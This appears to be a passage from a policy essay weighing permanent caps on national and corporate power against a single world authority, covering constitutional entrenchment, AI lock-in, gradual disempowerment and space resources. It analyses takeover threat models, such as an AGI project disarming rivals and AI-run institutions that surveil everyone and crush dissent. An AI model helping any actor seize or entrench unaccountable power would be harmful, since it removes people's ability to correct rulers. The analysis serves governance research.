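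The most useful finding for a cap is that equality seems dangerous mainly when one side is overtaking the other. A cap that froze each side's strength would put rivals in the safer middle row of the table, but a cap on chips alone might not. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a state six months behind gets only about 41% as much out of the same chips, and one discovery could reverse the order within weeks. Rivals might then overtake each other repeatedly and in secret.

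None of this research covers a world with a single authority, since even the most unequal pairs of states in the data existed among dozens of others. A single authority would end wars between states by definition, but civil wars could continue. James Fearon and David Laitin (2003) counted 25 interstate wars between 1945 and 1999, which killed about 3.3 million people in battle, and 127 civil wars, which killed at least 16.2 million. To prevent them, a world government would have to win people's loyalty or be able to crush any revolt. AI could make crushing revolts much easier, which is a large part of why such a government is frightening.

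### One authority need not be one ruler

Defenders of a single authority rarely have a dictator in mind. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major matters such as taxation and the division of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a superintelligent machine that kept the peace and otherwise went almost unnoticed. People living under a singleton could pursue as many different aims as the citizens of a liberal state do now.

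In Bostrom's broad sense, even a moral code could be a singleton if it coordinated the world's behaviour and everyone found it worthwhile to follow and enforce. A permanent cap that nobody could overthrow would come close to being a singleton. It would prevent threats to its own supremacy but control little else. The disagreement between supporters of caps and supporters of a singleton is therefore partly about how much the highest rules should cover and who should be able to change them.

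A world government might also arrive without anyone choosing it. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, describe how this could happen:

1. The first project to build AGI decides what the system's constitution requires, and its board settles whatever the constitution leaves unclear.
2. The AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, which remains under the board's control.
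3. The project can then automate over 99% of the economy, raise an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up.
4. Other countries get back only as much power as the project chooses to give them.

The second step is the most doubtful. MacAskill and Hadshar say only that nobody can rule out such a fast and concentrated advance, and they present their conclusions as weakly held. They infer that a coalition of democratic governments should run the project, under temporary terms and with fixed voting weights. Fixed weights prevent a country from gaining votes by creating millions of digital citizens, so they are a kind of cap, applied inside the single authority instead of between rivals.

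A simple model illustrates the advantage of a coalition. If each leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and *n* leaders must agree to do it, the chance that they all agree is 0.2<sup>n</sup>, or 0.16% with four leaders. But this assumes that the leaders' inclinations are independent, and authoritarian movements often spread from one country to another. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an authoritarian wave in which each leader is 90% likely to want autocracy, and that each is 12% likely to want it otherwise. Each leader's overall chance is still about 20%, but the chance that all four agree rises to 6.6%, about 40 times as high.

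The other difficulty is deciding which countries can join. MacAskill and Hadshar cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% of people in the countries likely to join the project. They see this as a reason not to give every country a vote. But exclusion would also give people in the other countries reason to fear the project, so MacAskill and Hadshar want to offer those countries large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty.

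A bolder argument for control by one person or a small group is that power corrupts people only when they have to struggle for it, and that holding it securely would improve them. On this view, rulers have usually done harm because they feared being overthrown, wanted their subjects' wealth or believed flattering advisers. Someone with secure power and a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, more wealth than they could use, and honest advice whenever they asked for it. Most people wish others well more than ill, so such a ruler would probably become kinder over the centuries.

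No ruler has ever been in that position, so the claim is hard to test, but history is not encouraging. King Leopold II of Belgium was rich and secure at home, yet he ran the Congo as a private colony where forced labour for rubber killed enormous numbers of people. A powerful ruler would also have to want honest advice. One who preferred praise could order the AI to provide it, and no crisis would force a change of mind.

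### Who would correct a single authority?

Belgium took the Congo from King Leopold II in 1908, under pressure from a long campaign abroad and from the British government. A world ruler would face no foreign governments. Bostrom lists other ways that states limit the damage when one of them goes wrong: they can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants, pass on their inventions or serve as an example to its reformers. None of these would work against a bad single world authority. A good one could preserve some of them by keeping a variety of societies within it, but it could also stop doing so.

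In a toy model, suppose any government has a 1% chance each year of becoming terrible. If outside pressure gives a terrible government a 4% chance each year of recovering, about a fifth of governments will be terrible at any time in the long run. With five governments, all would be terrible at once only about 0.03% of the time. A single authority with the same 1% risk and no chance of recovery would have a 63% chance of being terrible after a century.

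Several capped powers might destroy one another. If the risk of a devastating war between them is 0.5% a year, it reaches 39% over a century. A single authority designed well enough to have only a 0.1% yearly risk of going bad would have a risk of under 10% over the same period. Which arrangement is more dangerous depends on whether several powers are more likely to ruin the world than one authority is to become permanently bad, and nobody has reliable estimates of either risk.

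One further reason to prefer several powers is that a struggle for sole control of the world offers the largest possible prize and rewards whoever is most willing to lie, threaten and strike first. Such a person could also take over a well-designed authority later. Another reason is that choosing several powers is easier to reverse if it proves to be a mistake. They could unite if their rivalry became too dangerous, unless a permanent cap forbade it, while a single authority with good enough surveillance could prevent anyone from ever leaving.

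### A narrow authority over a few dangers

A compromise would cap every actor's power in general but create a common authority over a short list of dangers. Bostrom's argument requires no more than this. He says the world needs to be able to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and settle the few disputes that could devastate civilisation, but need not be able to make states cooperate on anything else. His argument doesn't favour caps, though, because he notes that a superpower able to impose a solution in an emergency would also be enough.

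Whether such an authority could stay narrow depends on the danger.

| Danger | What the authority must control | Can its powers stay narrow? |
|---|---|---|
| Home-made plagues | DNA synthesis and some laboratories | Yes, while there are few suppliers |
| Weapons that reward striking first | The largest powers' arsenals | Its remit can, but it needs great strength |
| Bombs made from household materials | What everyone does at home | No |
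| Competition that wears away values | Taxes, ownership and growth everywhere | No |

The compromise works best when a danger passes through a bottleneck. A few closely watched companies could make DNA for every laboratory, so nobody would need their own machine. Advanced chips have a similar bottleneck. Dangerous weapons are harder to control, because disarming a great power raises all the problems of enforcement without dominance. Bostrom suggests that the authority might keep some nuclear weapons as a safeguard against cheating, which would make it a military power itself.

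Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a "freedom tag" that everyone would wear around the neck, with cameras and microphones monitored by AI, to stop people from building bombs at home. At $140 per person, the tags would cost about $1.1 trillion a year worldwide. The authority's remit might still fit in one sentence, but whoever controlled the tags could find and stop any political opponent. Requiring several independent parties to approve each search would help, unless they all wanted to stop the same opponent.

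Bostrom doubts that states would have time to create such an authority if they waited for a danger to appear, since a blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction within days of the discovery behind it, while treaties can take decades. He considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. That would avoid some of the harm, but the next government could then switch on a complete system of control.

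The mixed design therefore answers much, but not all, of the objection to caps. If household bombs are likely, the world may need an authority that can watch everyone, and caps on other kinds of power would do little to protect people from it. If such bombs are unlikely, a few narrow controls look safer than a general world government.

### Losing influence without breaking a cap

Caps and a single authority both concern how much power actors have relative to one another. People could also lose control to AI systems in general without any actor gaining power relative to the others. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without AI systems plotting it.

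Their starting point is that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Wages make up about 60% of American national income, and consumers do about 70% of the spending, so companies have to make what people want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that live on oil money need their citizens less, so they can give them less attention. If AI did the work, paid the taxes and staffed the police, every state could become like the oil states.

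A share cap would not detect people gradually handing decisions to AI in every state. Suppose five states each hold 20% of the world's compute, and people make 80% of the important decisions in each. If every government hands a tenth of the remaining human decisions to AI each year, people will make fewer than 10% of the important decisions after 20 years, though each state will still hold 20% of the compute.

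Caps might even speed this up. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and states that insist on human oversight to lose ground to those that don't. Rivals of nearly equal strength would feel this pressure most, because they could lose their position through a small delay. A single authority could move slowly without that risk, which is perhaps the best argument for having one. But it would not need its citizens any more than the five states did, and its citizens could not move to a country that treated them better.

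One remedy would be to cap AI systems as a class, by limiting the total wealth they may own or the share of decisions they may make without human approval. Kulveit and colleagues discuss such restrictions, along with taxes on AI revenue to support human work, but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more valuable the forbidden uses are, the more reason companies have to evade the rules, and countries that gave up the benefits would fall behind those that didn't. Using the state to protect people from the market could also backfire, because citizens who live on government payments depend on the government more than it depends on them.

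Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out resistance. Its feedback loops all make matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. But people react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, and Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause mass movements and major conflict before the technology arrives. He identifies ways the trend might slow or reverse, but doesn't estimate how strong their effects would be.

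Kulveit and colleagues expect opposition to weaken as AI improves, because governments could predict protests and break them up without relying on human police. Both accounts could be right about different periods. A strike or a mutiny can stop a government only while it still needs workers and soldiers, so any limit on AI's total influence would have to be in force before that need ends.

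## Can a cap be made permanent, and should it be?

If a limit on power has to be in force before governments stop needing workers and soldiers, it also has to survive afterwards, because people would then find it much harder to restore. Treaties are a poor model for this because any party can leave. Drafters of constitutions have tried for 250 years to stop later majorities from changing certain rules, so constitutions are a better model.

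### Rules that majorities cannot change

Entrenching a rule means making it harder to change than an ordinary law, or impossible to change. Most constitutions entrench all their contents to some degree, for example by requiring a two-thirds vote, a referendum, or approval by two successive parliaments. About four in five of the national constitutions in force at the end of 2015 also gave certain clauses extra protection.

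One clause of the US Constitution entrenches a share of power. Amendments normally need two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, but none may deprive a state of its equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. Each state's 2 of the 100 senators are therefore both its minimum and its maximum. *Amending the Constitution* (2022), part of the official commentary Constitution Annotated, traces the clause to Roger Sherman of Connecticut, who feared that three-quarters of the states might combine to abolish a small state or take away its equality.

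The clause could accommodate new states without an amendment because it guarantees each state an equal vote in the Senate, not a fixed share. Each state's share fell from 7.7% with 13 states to 2% with 50. But the clause has also kept votes equal as state populations have grown more unequal. In 1790 Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware, while California now has nearly 70 times as many as Wyoming. The clause also doesn't clearly protect the Senate's powers, so an amendment that moved most of them to the House might leave every state with an equal vote in a chamber that did very little. A cap on compute would likewise become meaningless if compute stopped mattering.

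Some scholars think Americans could get around the clause by first repealing it and then changing the votes. Constitution Annotated says this would still violate the text. Anyone drafting a cap could avoid the argument by also protecting the amendment rule.

A permanent cap could not easily copy the U.S. Constitution's rule that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. A state can give up that guarantee because the guarantee belongs to it. A limit on one actor's power protects all the others, so they would all have to consent to a change. The United States tried requiring unanimous consent under its first charter, the Articles of Confederation, which declared the union perpetual and let any state block a change. Some reforms failed with the support of 11 or 12 of the 13 states. The Philadelphia convention then wrote a new constitution without following the Articles'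 amendment procedure.

Germany's Basic Law bars any amendment that touches the principles of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, or that abolishes the division of the country into states. The drafters remembered the Enabling Act of 1933, which had let the Nazis dismantle democracy with an appearance of legality. They did not expect a clause to stop another dictator. Thomas Dehler, who became justice minister, said it would only prevent one from claiming to have acted lawfully. That would be useful for a cap too, because rivals can unite more easily against an open breach than against a disputed amendment. The rest of the Basic Law can change, and the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Constitution of the Federal Republic of Germany* counts over 60 amendments since 1949.

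### How entrenched limits fail

Most constitutions are short-lived. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) traced 792 of them from 1789 to 2006 and found that they lasted 17 years on average. It estimates that half end within 18 years and only 19% reach 50.

Constitutions that are hard to amend tend to be replaced sooner. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder. Elkins and colleagues reason that a leader who can't adapt the rules will replace them. They controlled for wars, coups, wealth and ethnic divisions, but stable countries may also be more willing to write flexible constitutions, so flexibility may not explain the whole difference.

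A constitution can also survive because politicians amend away the limit its drafters cared about. In Brazil, Argentina and Colombia, presidents obtained amendments that let them run for re-election. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela could not get amendments past their legislatures, so they replaced the constitutions. Elkins and colleagues present Mexico as the exception, because its widely respected constitution has kept presidents to one term since 1917. Even there, Congress relaxed the rule in the 1920s so that Álvaro Obregón could return. He won the election but was assassinated before taking office, and Congress later restored the limit.

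Honduras gave its one-term presidential limit about as much legal protection as a rule can have. The 1982 constitution made it unamendable, and anyone who promoted re-election risked losing their citizenship and spending 5 to 10 years in prison. In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya tried to hold a referendum on rewriting the constitution, and his opponents used the clause to justify removing him from power.

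Six years later the Supreme Court set the limit aside. Marsteintredet (2015) writes in *The Honduran Supreme Court Renders Inapplicable Unamendable Constitutional Provisions* that the judges reasoned that the ban restricted free speech and political participation, and that Honduran democracy had become stable enough not to need it. In 2012 Congress, led by Juan Orlando Hernández, had removed four Supreme Court judges. Hernández was president by the time of the ruling and won a second term in 2017. Landau and Sheppard (2015) note in *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits* that the political forces that had ousted Zelaya in the name of the limit now found it an obstacle.

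The limit probably failed because the people it restrained had gained influence over the court that interpreted it. An actor trying to escape a power cap would seek the same influence over the body that measures compute and decides whose chips to count together.

### Values that machines could keep

Human judges die, change their minds and give in to pressure. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AI could remove these weaknesses. They think artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They don't claim that anyone will do so, or that it would generally be good. Their argument has four steps:

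1. **Store the goal without error.** Written laws leave later readers guessing about new cases. An institution could instead store whole AI minds that understand the goal and can judge those cases. It could keep many copies in different places and correct any that became damaged.
2. **Use AI systems to carry it out.** Human staff have ambitions of their own. AI systems that shared the institution's goal could do every job it needed done.
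3. **Check for drift.** A system might change its values as it learned about the world. The institution could start a fresh copy for each hard decision, brief several copies in different ways and compare their verdicts.
4. **Prevent disruption.** The institution could keep backups all over the Earth, and use its overwhelming power to stop anyone from destroying it.

The first step relies on ordinary engineering. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of damage, a majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and a majority of five about once in 100,000.

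Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the second and third steps are less certain. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably share a goal. An institution without rivals would face an easier version of the problem, since it could use slow, costly methods and would need only human-level systems. The institution could also ban any argument that kept changing its judges' minds, even if that meant ending progress in philosophy.

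The fourth step assumes a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power. Such an institution could assign an AI system to watch every person if necessary, and could stop anyone from building a rival. A power cap forbids any such institution and deliberately keeps strong rivals in existence, and those rivals could intervene. Foreign intervention, which ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, is one of the causes to which Finnveden and colleagues attribute the fall of past regimes.

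They discuss worlds with several powers only in passing. They think values might stabilise without a dominant institution if technology had stopped advancing, people no longer aged, AI faithfully served any goal, and no goal gave its holders a competitive advantage. Capped powers might struggle to meet the last condition. A dominant coalition can stay ahead even if its values slow it down slightly, but a slight disadvantage can decide which of several equal powers wins.

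Another passage is about what would happen if humanity met an alien civilisation of similar strength. If defence were easier than attack, each side could keep its territory and its values indefinitely. If not, the outcome would be hard to predict. The same reasoning should apply to capped powers on Earth.

Finnveden and colleagues also suggest that rivals could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise and arm those systems to enforce it. That would solve the problem of promises nobody can enforce later. But those systems would themselves be a dominant institution, as would any AI enforcer able to defeat every state.

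Without such an enforcer, each capped power could still apply the first three steps at home. The result might be three or four regimes with permanently fixed values and an unstable balance between them. A cap would not prevent that, because it limits each regime's power, not how it treats its own people.

Their work also gives a reason to make a cap last. If there is some chance every year that the world enters a state it can never leave, the world will eventually enter one. A cap that held for 50 years and then lapsed might only postpone permanent rule by a single actor.

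### How small the yearly risk must be

If a cap has the same chance *r* of collapsing every year, its chance of lasting *T* years is (1 − r)<sup>T</sup>.

| Years | Chance of lasting, at a 1% yearly risk | Yearly risk that gives a 90% chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 1 in 475 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 in 950 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 1 in 9.5 million |

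Constitutions fall far short of these targets. If half fail within 18 years, the average yearly risk of failure is about 3.8%, and only 2% would last a century. A cap among several powers is even harder to maintain if any one of them can break it. With five powers, the yearly risk of each one breaking the cap would have to be about 1 in 47,000 for the cap to have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years.

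AI could make each year riskier. Finnveden and colleagues expect political change to speed up once AI does much of the thinking behind it. If events moved ten times as fast, a century would carry as much risk as a millennium does now, and the 37% in the table would fall to 0.004%.

Nobody knows the true risk that any design of cap will fail, and averaging the possible risks understates its chance of lasting. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.001%. The cap then has an almost 50% chance of lasting a thousand years, because it would almost certainly last at the lower risk and almost certainly fail at the higher one. Calculating from the average risk of about 0.5% a year would put that chance at only 0.7%.

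A cap could also survive occasional breaches. If someone broke it in 1% of years but the others restored it 99 times out of 100, the yearly risk of losing it for good would be 1 in 10,000, and it would have about a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years. The need to restore the cap after a breach is a reason to set it well below the level at which a cheat could win immediately, so that the others have time to respond.

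### Mistakes would last too

Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and the telegraph. Portugal's 1976 constitution, written after a revolution, made collective ownership of the main means of production unamendable. This soon restricted politicians, especially after Portugal joined the European Communities in 1986. In 1989, parliament rewrote the list of protected principles by ordinary amendment.

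ConstitutionNet's *Limitations to constitutional amendments* warns drafters that even consensus in parliament, with strong public support, may not be enough to change an unamendable clause. A permanent cap fixed in today's chip units would eventually stop making sense, and its parties would have to either obey it anyway or ignore a rule they had called permanent. If they ignored it once, they could more easily do so again.

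How much risk of error to accept depends on what the cap prevents. Suppose entrenchment reduces the chance that someone dismantles the cap and takes over from 10% to 5%, and a takeover is ten times as bad as living under a badly designed cap. Entrenchment is then worth it unless the chance of bad design is above 50%. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the threshold would be 5%. But Elkins and colleagues' results suggest that extreme rigidity might make the cap more likely to fall, in which case such rigidity would have no benefit to offset the risk of error.

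A cap could itself be a mistake. If anyone could make a weapon of mass destruction at home, the world might need a single strong authority.

William MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a society that is on track for a nearly ideal future without yet knowing what that future is. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he compares aiming for a viatopia to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they choose a direction. He distrusts fixed utopias because each generation's ideal society has looked terrible to its descendants. He provisionally suggests that a viatopia should, among other things, keep many futures possible but be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its arrangements.

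A cap stops one actor from choosing everyone's future, but a permanent cap also rules out every future in which people decide to unite. One way to prevent such control while leaving that choice open is to protect the decision-making process more strongly than any particular decision. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest that an institution might resist every kind of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic votes.

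MacAskill also thinks a society with superintelligent help might not need long to work out what it wants. If 50 years were enough, a cap with about a 1 in 475 risk of failing each year would have a 90% chance of lasting that long.

### Four ways to write the rule

**A fixed cap** would permanently set how power is measured and the maximum percentage any one actor may hold. It is formally the most permanent option but perhaps the least likely to last, for the same reasons that rigid constitutions are short-lived.

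**A fixed principle with revisable numbers** might bar any actor from becoming strong enough to defeat all the others together. Every few years, the parties would update how they measure power and the percentage at which they cap it. Norway's constitution takes a similar approach. Its unamendable clause, the oldest in the world still in force, has protected only the document's principles and spirit since 1814.

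Revisions could make the principle meaningless, for instance by raising the limit from 30% to 45% and then to 60%. A fixed outer bound would help, such as a rule that the limit must always stay below half. The parties could also require a large majority for any revision, as they might for changes to the rules built into chips, and a second vote several years later. Maryland's 1776 constitution worked somewhat like this, since a newly elected assembly had to confirm each amendment. The principle would still depend on inspections, which become harder as hidden chips need less electricity.

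**A rule that can only loosen** would appeal to the leading party, because the others could not demand further cuts after the first. The parties could raise a cap that was too strict but never lower it, even if it proved too loose. If they raised a 20% cap by 5 points every 25 years, it would reach 50% after 150 years. The American limit on television audiences has loosened even without such a rule.

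**A cap that lapses unless renewed** would avoid binding people who never agreed to it. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire after 19 years, by which time he estimated that most of the adults who had adopted it would be dead. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, finds that only half last longer than that anyway. Expiry is most valuable when the rule is bad. The US Constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and didn't allow that clause to be amended until then. Congress banned the imports from the first day it could.

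Expiry is dangerous for a good rule. If a cap came up for renewal every 20 years and the parties had a 90% chance of renewing it each time, it would have a 66% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. An actor that hoped to dominate would only have to block one renewal. Regular reviews would be safer if the existing cap stayed in force whenever the parties failed to agree on a new one.

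A cap that lapses is temporary, however often the parties renew it, and a cap that can only loosen is permanent only if there is a limit on how far it can loosen. A cap with a fixed principle and revisable numbers best fits the word "permanent", although people should be able to repeal even the principle if they turn out to need a single authority. Repeal might require nine-tenths of the parties to vote for it twice, ten years apart, so that no single actor under a 30% cap, and no small group, could repeal it alone.

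## How would a cap apply to space and its resources?

A cap that counted only what is on Earth would leave out nearly all the energy an actor could ever use. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, and the Earth receives about 1 part in 2.2 billion of that. An actor that captured the same fraction in space would have as much sunlight as the whole planet receives.

The mirrors for this would not take much material. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) assumes mirrors weighing about 4 kilograms per square metre, orbiting the Sun at Mercury's distance. At that weight, an iron asteroid less than 3 kilometres across contains enough metal for mirrors that collect as much sunlight as the Earth receives.

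Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes how a country or company could use resources in space to turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority without attacking anyone. As a toy example, suppose five states each hold 20 units of compute on Earth under a 20% cap. One of them also has 0.01 units in space, which it doubles every year. After a little over 13 years it has 100 units in space and 60% of the combined total, but inspectors who count only compute on Earth still record 20%.

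### How small a start would be enough

Armstrong and Sandberg also work out what it would take to settle other galaxies:

1. Machines build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They use the power to mine the planet and put more collectors into orbit around the Sun, which supply power for more mining. Mercury is gone in about 31 years.
2. The collectors power fixed launchers, which fire probes at every galaxy within reach.
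3. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself and other equipment from an asteroid. A rocket slows the probe down when it arrives.
4. The replicator builds new collectors and sends probes to the other stars in its galaxy.

| Rocket for slowing down | Probe's mass | Speed, as a share of light's | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all the launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
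| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The plan assumes that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task. An acorn weighs about a gram and grows into an oak, so a 30-gram replicator may not be absurd. If the replicator had to weigh 500 tonnes, as in a cautious 1980 design, powering the launches would take between about 900 and 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust between galaxies the weakest. If there were ten times as much coarse dust, probes would struggle to get beyond the Milky Way's immediate neighbours.

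A single launch needs very little power by these standards. With the same efficiencies, an actor using only the sunlight that reaches Earth could launch a fission probe about every five hours. Even a cap of 0.01% of the Sun's output would allow far more launches, so a cap on energy could not control settlement without a separate rule about who may leave.

### What the law limits

No existing law caps anyone's share of space. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty (1967) forbids nations to appropriate the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. It doesn't mention the material that miners extract. The American view is that miners can own what they extract without owning the celestial body, just as a fishing crew can own its catch without owning the sea. Critics reply that taking a body's resources is a way of appropriating it. If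 the American view is right, a company could mine away an entire asteroid without claiming it.

| Rule | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | National claims to territory; nuclear weapons in orbit | Ownership of extracted material; how much anyone may use |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | Ownership of resources still in the ground, anywhere in the solar system except Earth | How to share the benefits; the United States, China and Russia never joined |
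| National laws of the United States (2015), Luxembourg (2017), the United Arab Emirates (2019) and Japan (2021) | Mostly who may mine, through licences | Quantity; they let companies own what they extract |
| Artemis Accords, 2020 | Interference with other countries' operations, through "safety zones" | Quantity; they are not binding, and China and Russia have not signed |

None of these clearly covers sunlight. A ring of solar collectors occupies no territory, although a large enough one would block sunlight from reaching others. A state can also leave the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice.

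### The seabed's two percentages

The closest precedent for a numerical cap is in the Law of the Sea Convention (1982), which puts the seabed beyond national jurisdiction under an International Seabed Authority. Annex III, Article 6 limits how much of this seabed a state can hold for mining nodules, lumps of metal ore on the ocean floor. Within a circle of 400,000 square kilometres around any new area a state requests, its holdings may not exceed 30%, or 120,000 square kilometres. A state that holds 2% of all the international seabed open to mining can't get any more.

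The 2% limit is looser than it sounds. The international seabed covers very roughly 200 million square kilometres, so 2% could be nearly 4 million square kilometres, enough to cover most of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone in the Pacific, the most important known nodule field. Only the 30% limit stops one state from putting its whole allowance there. A cap on lunar land would need a local limit too, because the Moon's ice seems to lie mainly in craters near the poles.

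The Authority may waive both limits if it decides that no monopoly would result. A 1994 agreement, meant to win over industrial countries, removed the Convention's ceilings on production but left these percentages in the text. The Authority's rules for nodule exploration use only the general test of monopoly. By 2025 the Authority had approved exploration but no commercial mining, so the percentages had never limited a working mine.

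The limits apply to the states that sponsor mining, not to the companies behind it. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has held one exploration area of about 75,000 square kilometres through a subsidiary sponsored by Nauru and another through a subsidiary sponsored by Tonga. In April 2025 it also applied for permits from the United States, which never joined the Convention and so isn't bound by the percentages.

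### Data centres in orbit

A cap may first run into this problem in Earth orbit. In its application to the FCC, the US communications regulator, SpaceX called its planned data-centre satellites a first step towards harnessing "the Sun's full power" (FCC, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). The FCC approved up to a million of them on 25 November 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* that SpaceX must launch one by November 2033, a tenth by 2035 and all by 2040.

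SpaceX is unlikely to build orbital data centres quickly. Canales (2026), in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*, notes that the company's goal requires thousands of launches a year, while regulators have cleared about 145 for its Starship rocket. Canales used to work for Viasat, which opposed SpaceX's licence. Forethought is more optimistic in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), and estimates that orbital data centres will compete with those on the ground once launches cost about $100 per kilogram, down from about $1,500. Forethought doubts that they will hold a meaningful share of compute before 2030, but thinks they could account for most new capacity in the 2030s.

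A few small computing systems are already running in orbit. Forethought notes that 12 Chinese satellites have run a language model, and the Atlantic Council reports that the American startup Starcloud trained one in late 2025. In May, Shi and Christensen (2026) compiled a list of 1.16 million planned satellites for *To ODC or not to ODC*, and SpaceX accounts for about 86% of them.

Launch capacity is nearly as concentrated, though the figure depends on what one counts:

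- American companies carried out 59% of orbital launches in 2025, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review*.
- American satellites made up 85% of the tonnage, or 2,712 of 3,194 tonnes, in the data on Jonathan's Space Pages.
- SpaceX alone launched nearly 80% of the world's payload mass, according to the Bennett School (2026).

SpaceX can also keep its rivals' satellites on the ground. Reuters' *SpaceX’s satellite ambitions squeeze out rivals reliant on its rockets* (2026) found that about 79% of missions by its main rocket, Falcon 9, now carry its own Starlink satellites. At least seven other companies have heard that the rocket has no room until 2028 or 2029. A cap on satellite ownership would not limit this power, so launch capacity needs its own cap.

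Counting orbital compute should be fairly easy, because large solar panels are visible from the ground. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, so most of these chips would count towards the United States' share. Companies might respond by registering satellites elsewhere. Inspectors could not add a monitoring device after launch, so they would have to check the chips beforehand.

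### Enforcement at a distance

Within the solar system, a cap could work much as it does on Earth. Light takes about four hours to get from the Sun to Neptune, so chips there could still receive a monthly licence on time. But a signal to the nearest star and back takes about eight and a half years. If a settlement there doubled in size every year, it would be 19 times as large by the time a report reached Earth as when the report was sent. By the time a force sent in response arrived, travelling at 99% of the speed of light, the settlement would be more than 350 times as large.

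Some settlers could escape completely, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a group could head for one of these galaxies and be impossible to catch by the time anyone knew which way it had gone. By their figures, a probe travelling at 50% of the speed of light can reach only about 3% of the galaxies that a probe travelling at 99% can reach.

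They suggest that a dominant group might fill the universe with "police probes" before anyone could escape. Whoever programmed those probes, or could forbid all departures, would be the kind of dominant power a cap is meant to prevent.

Distance also makes a cap less necessary, because settlements that can't reach each other can't dominate each other. A cap therefore matters mostly among neighbours, unless someone far away could start a catastrophe that spreads across space.

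### Rules for leaving

The best time to enforce a rule on space settlers is before they leave. *AGI and Lock-in* gives separate waves of settlement in different directions as an example of how humanity could permanently lose the ability to coordinate. On its page for an interview with the researcher Anders Sandberg, 80,000 Hours writes that people may want to decide, while they still live close together, what should be true for all their descendants.

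**Limiting launches** is the most practical option today, since nobody can hide a large rocket. It would also limit the stock of compute in orbit, because nobody can repair the chips there. Forethought assumes that 9% of chips fail each year and that satellites last five years. On those assumptions, an actor allowed to launch 10 gigawatts of data centres a year would never have more than about 42 gigawatts working. But a 30% share cap on launches would be drastic, cutting American tonnage from 2,712 to about 207 if other countries launched no more than they did in 2025. Launch limits also stop working once factories in space can build from asteroids, and someone could hide a 30-gram replicator in a scientific cargo.

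**Assigning shares before departure** would give each party certain asteroids, stars or galaxies. The parties could then grow at different speeds without changing who owned what. With 4.1 billion galaxies to divide, there would be about one for every two people alive. The shares would need limits on resale, or one buyer could collect them all later.

If distant galaxies were auctioned and the proceeds split equally among everyone, people who care little about owning galaxies could take money instead. But an actor with three-quarters of the world's money could buy about three-quarters of the galaxies, so an auction would need a cap on purchases and a way to catch bidders secretly buying for someone else.

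**Building commitments into probes** would avoid the need to chase the probes later to enforce them. Each probe could carry AI systems that enforced the agreed division, and every party could inspect these systems before launch. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs only about two generations of probes to reach every star, so the instructions would have little opportunity to drift. But a mistake would be hard to correct. A correction sent ten years after a probe left would take another ten years to catch it if the probe was travelling at half the speed of light, but 990 years if it was travelling at 99%. The probe would also have to accept corrections, and whoever could issue them would have lasting power over it. The scheme could also fail if even one party launched probes without the commitments.

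### Divide now or wait?

An early division would probably favour whoever is strong now. If galaxies were divided among countries in proportion to their compute, the United States would get about 3.1 billion of the 4.1 billion galaxies. It would get about 1 billion if they were divided by economic output, and about 170 million if they were divided by population. People not yet born, and any AI systems that deserve a share, would have no part in choosing the formula.

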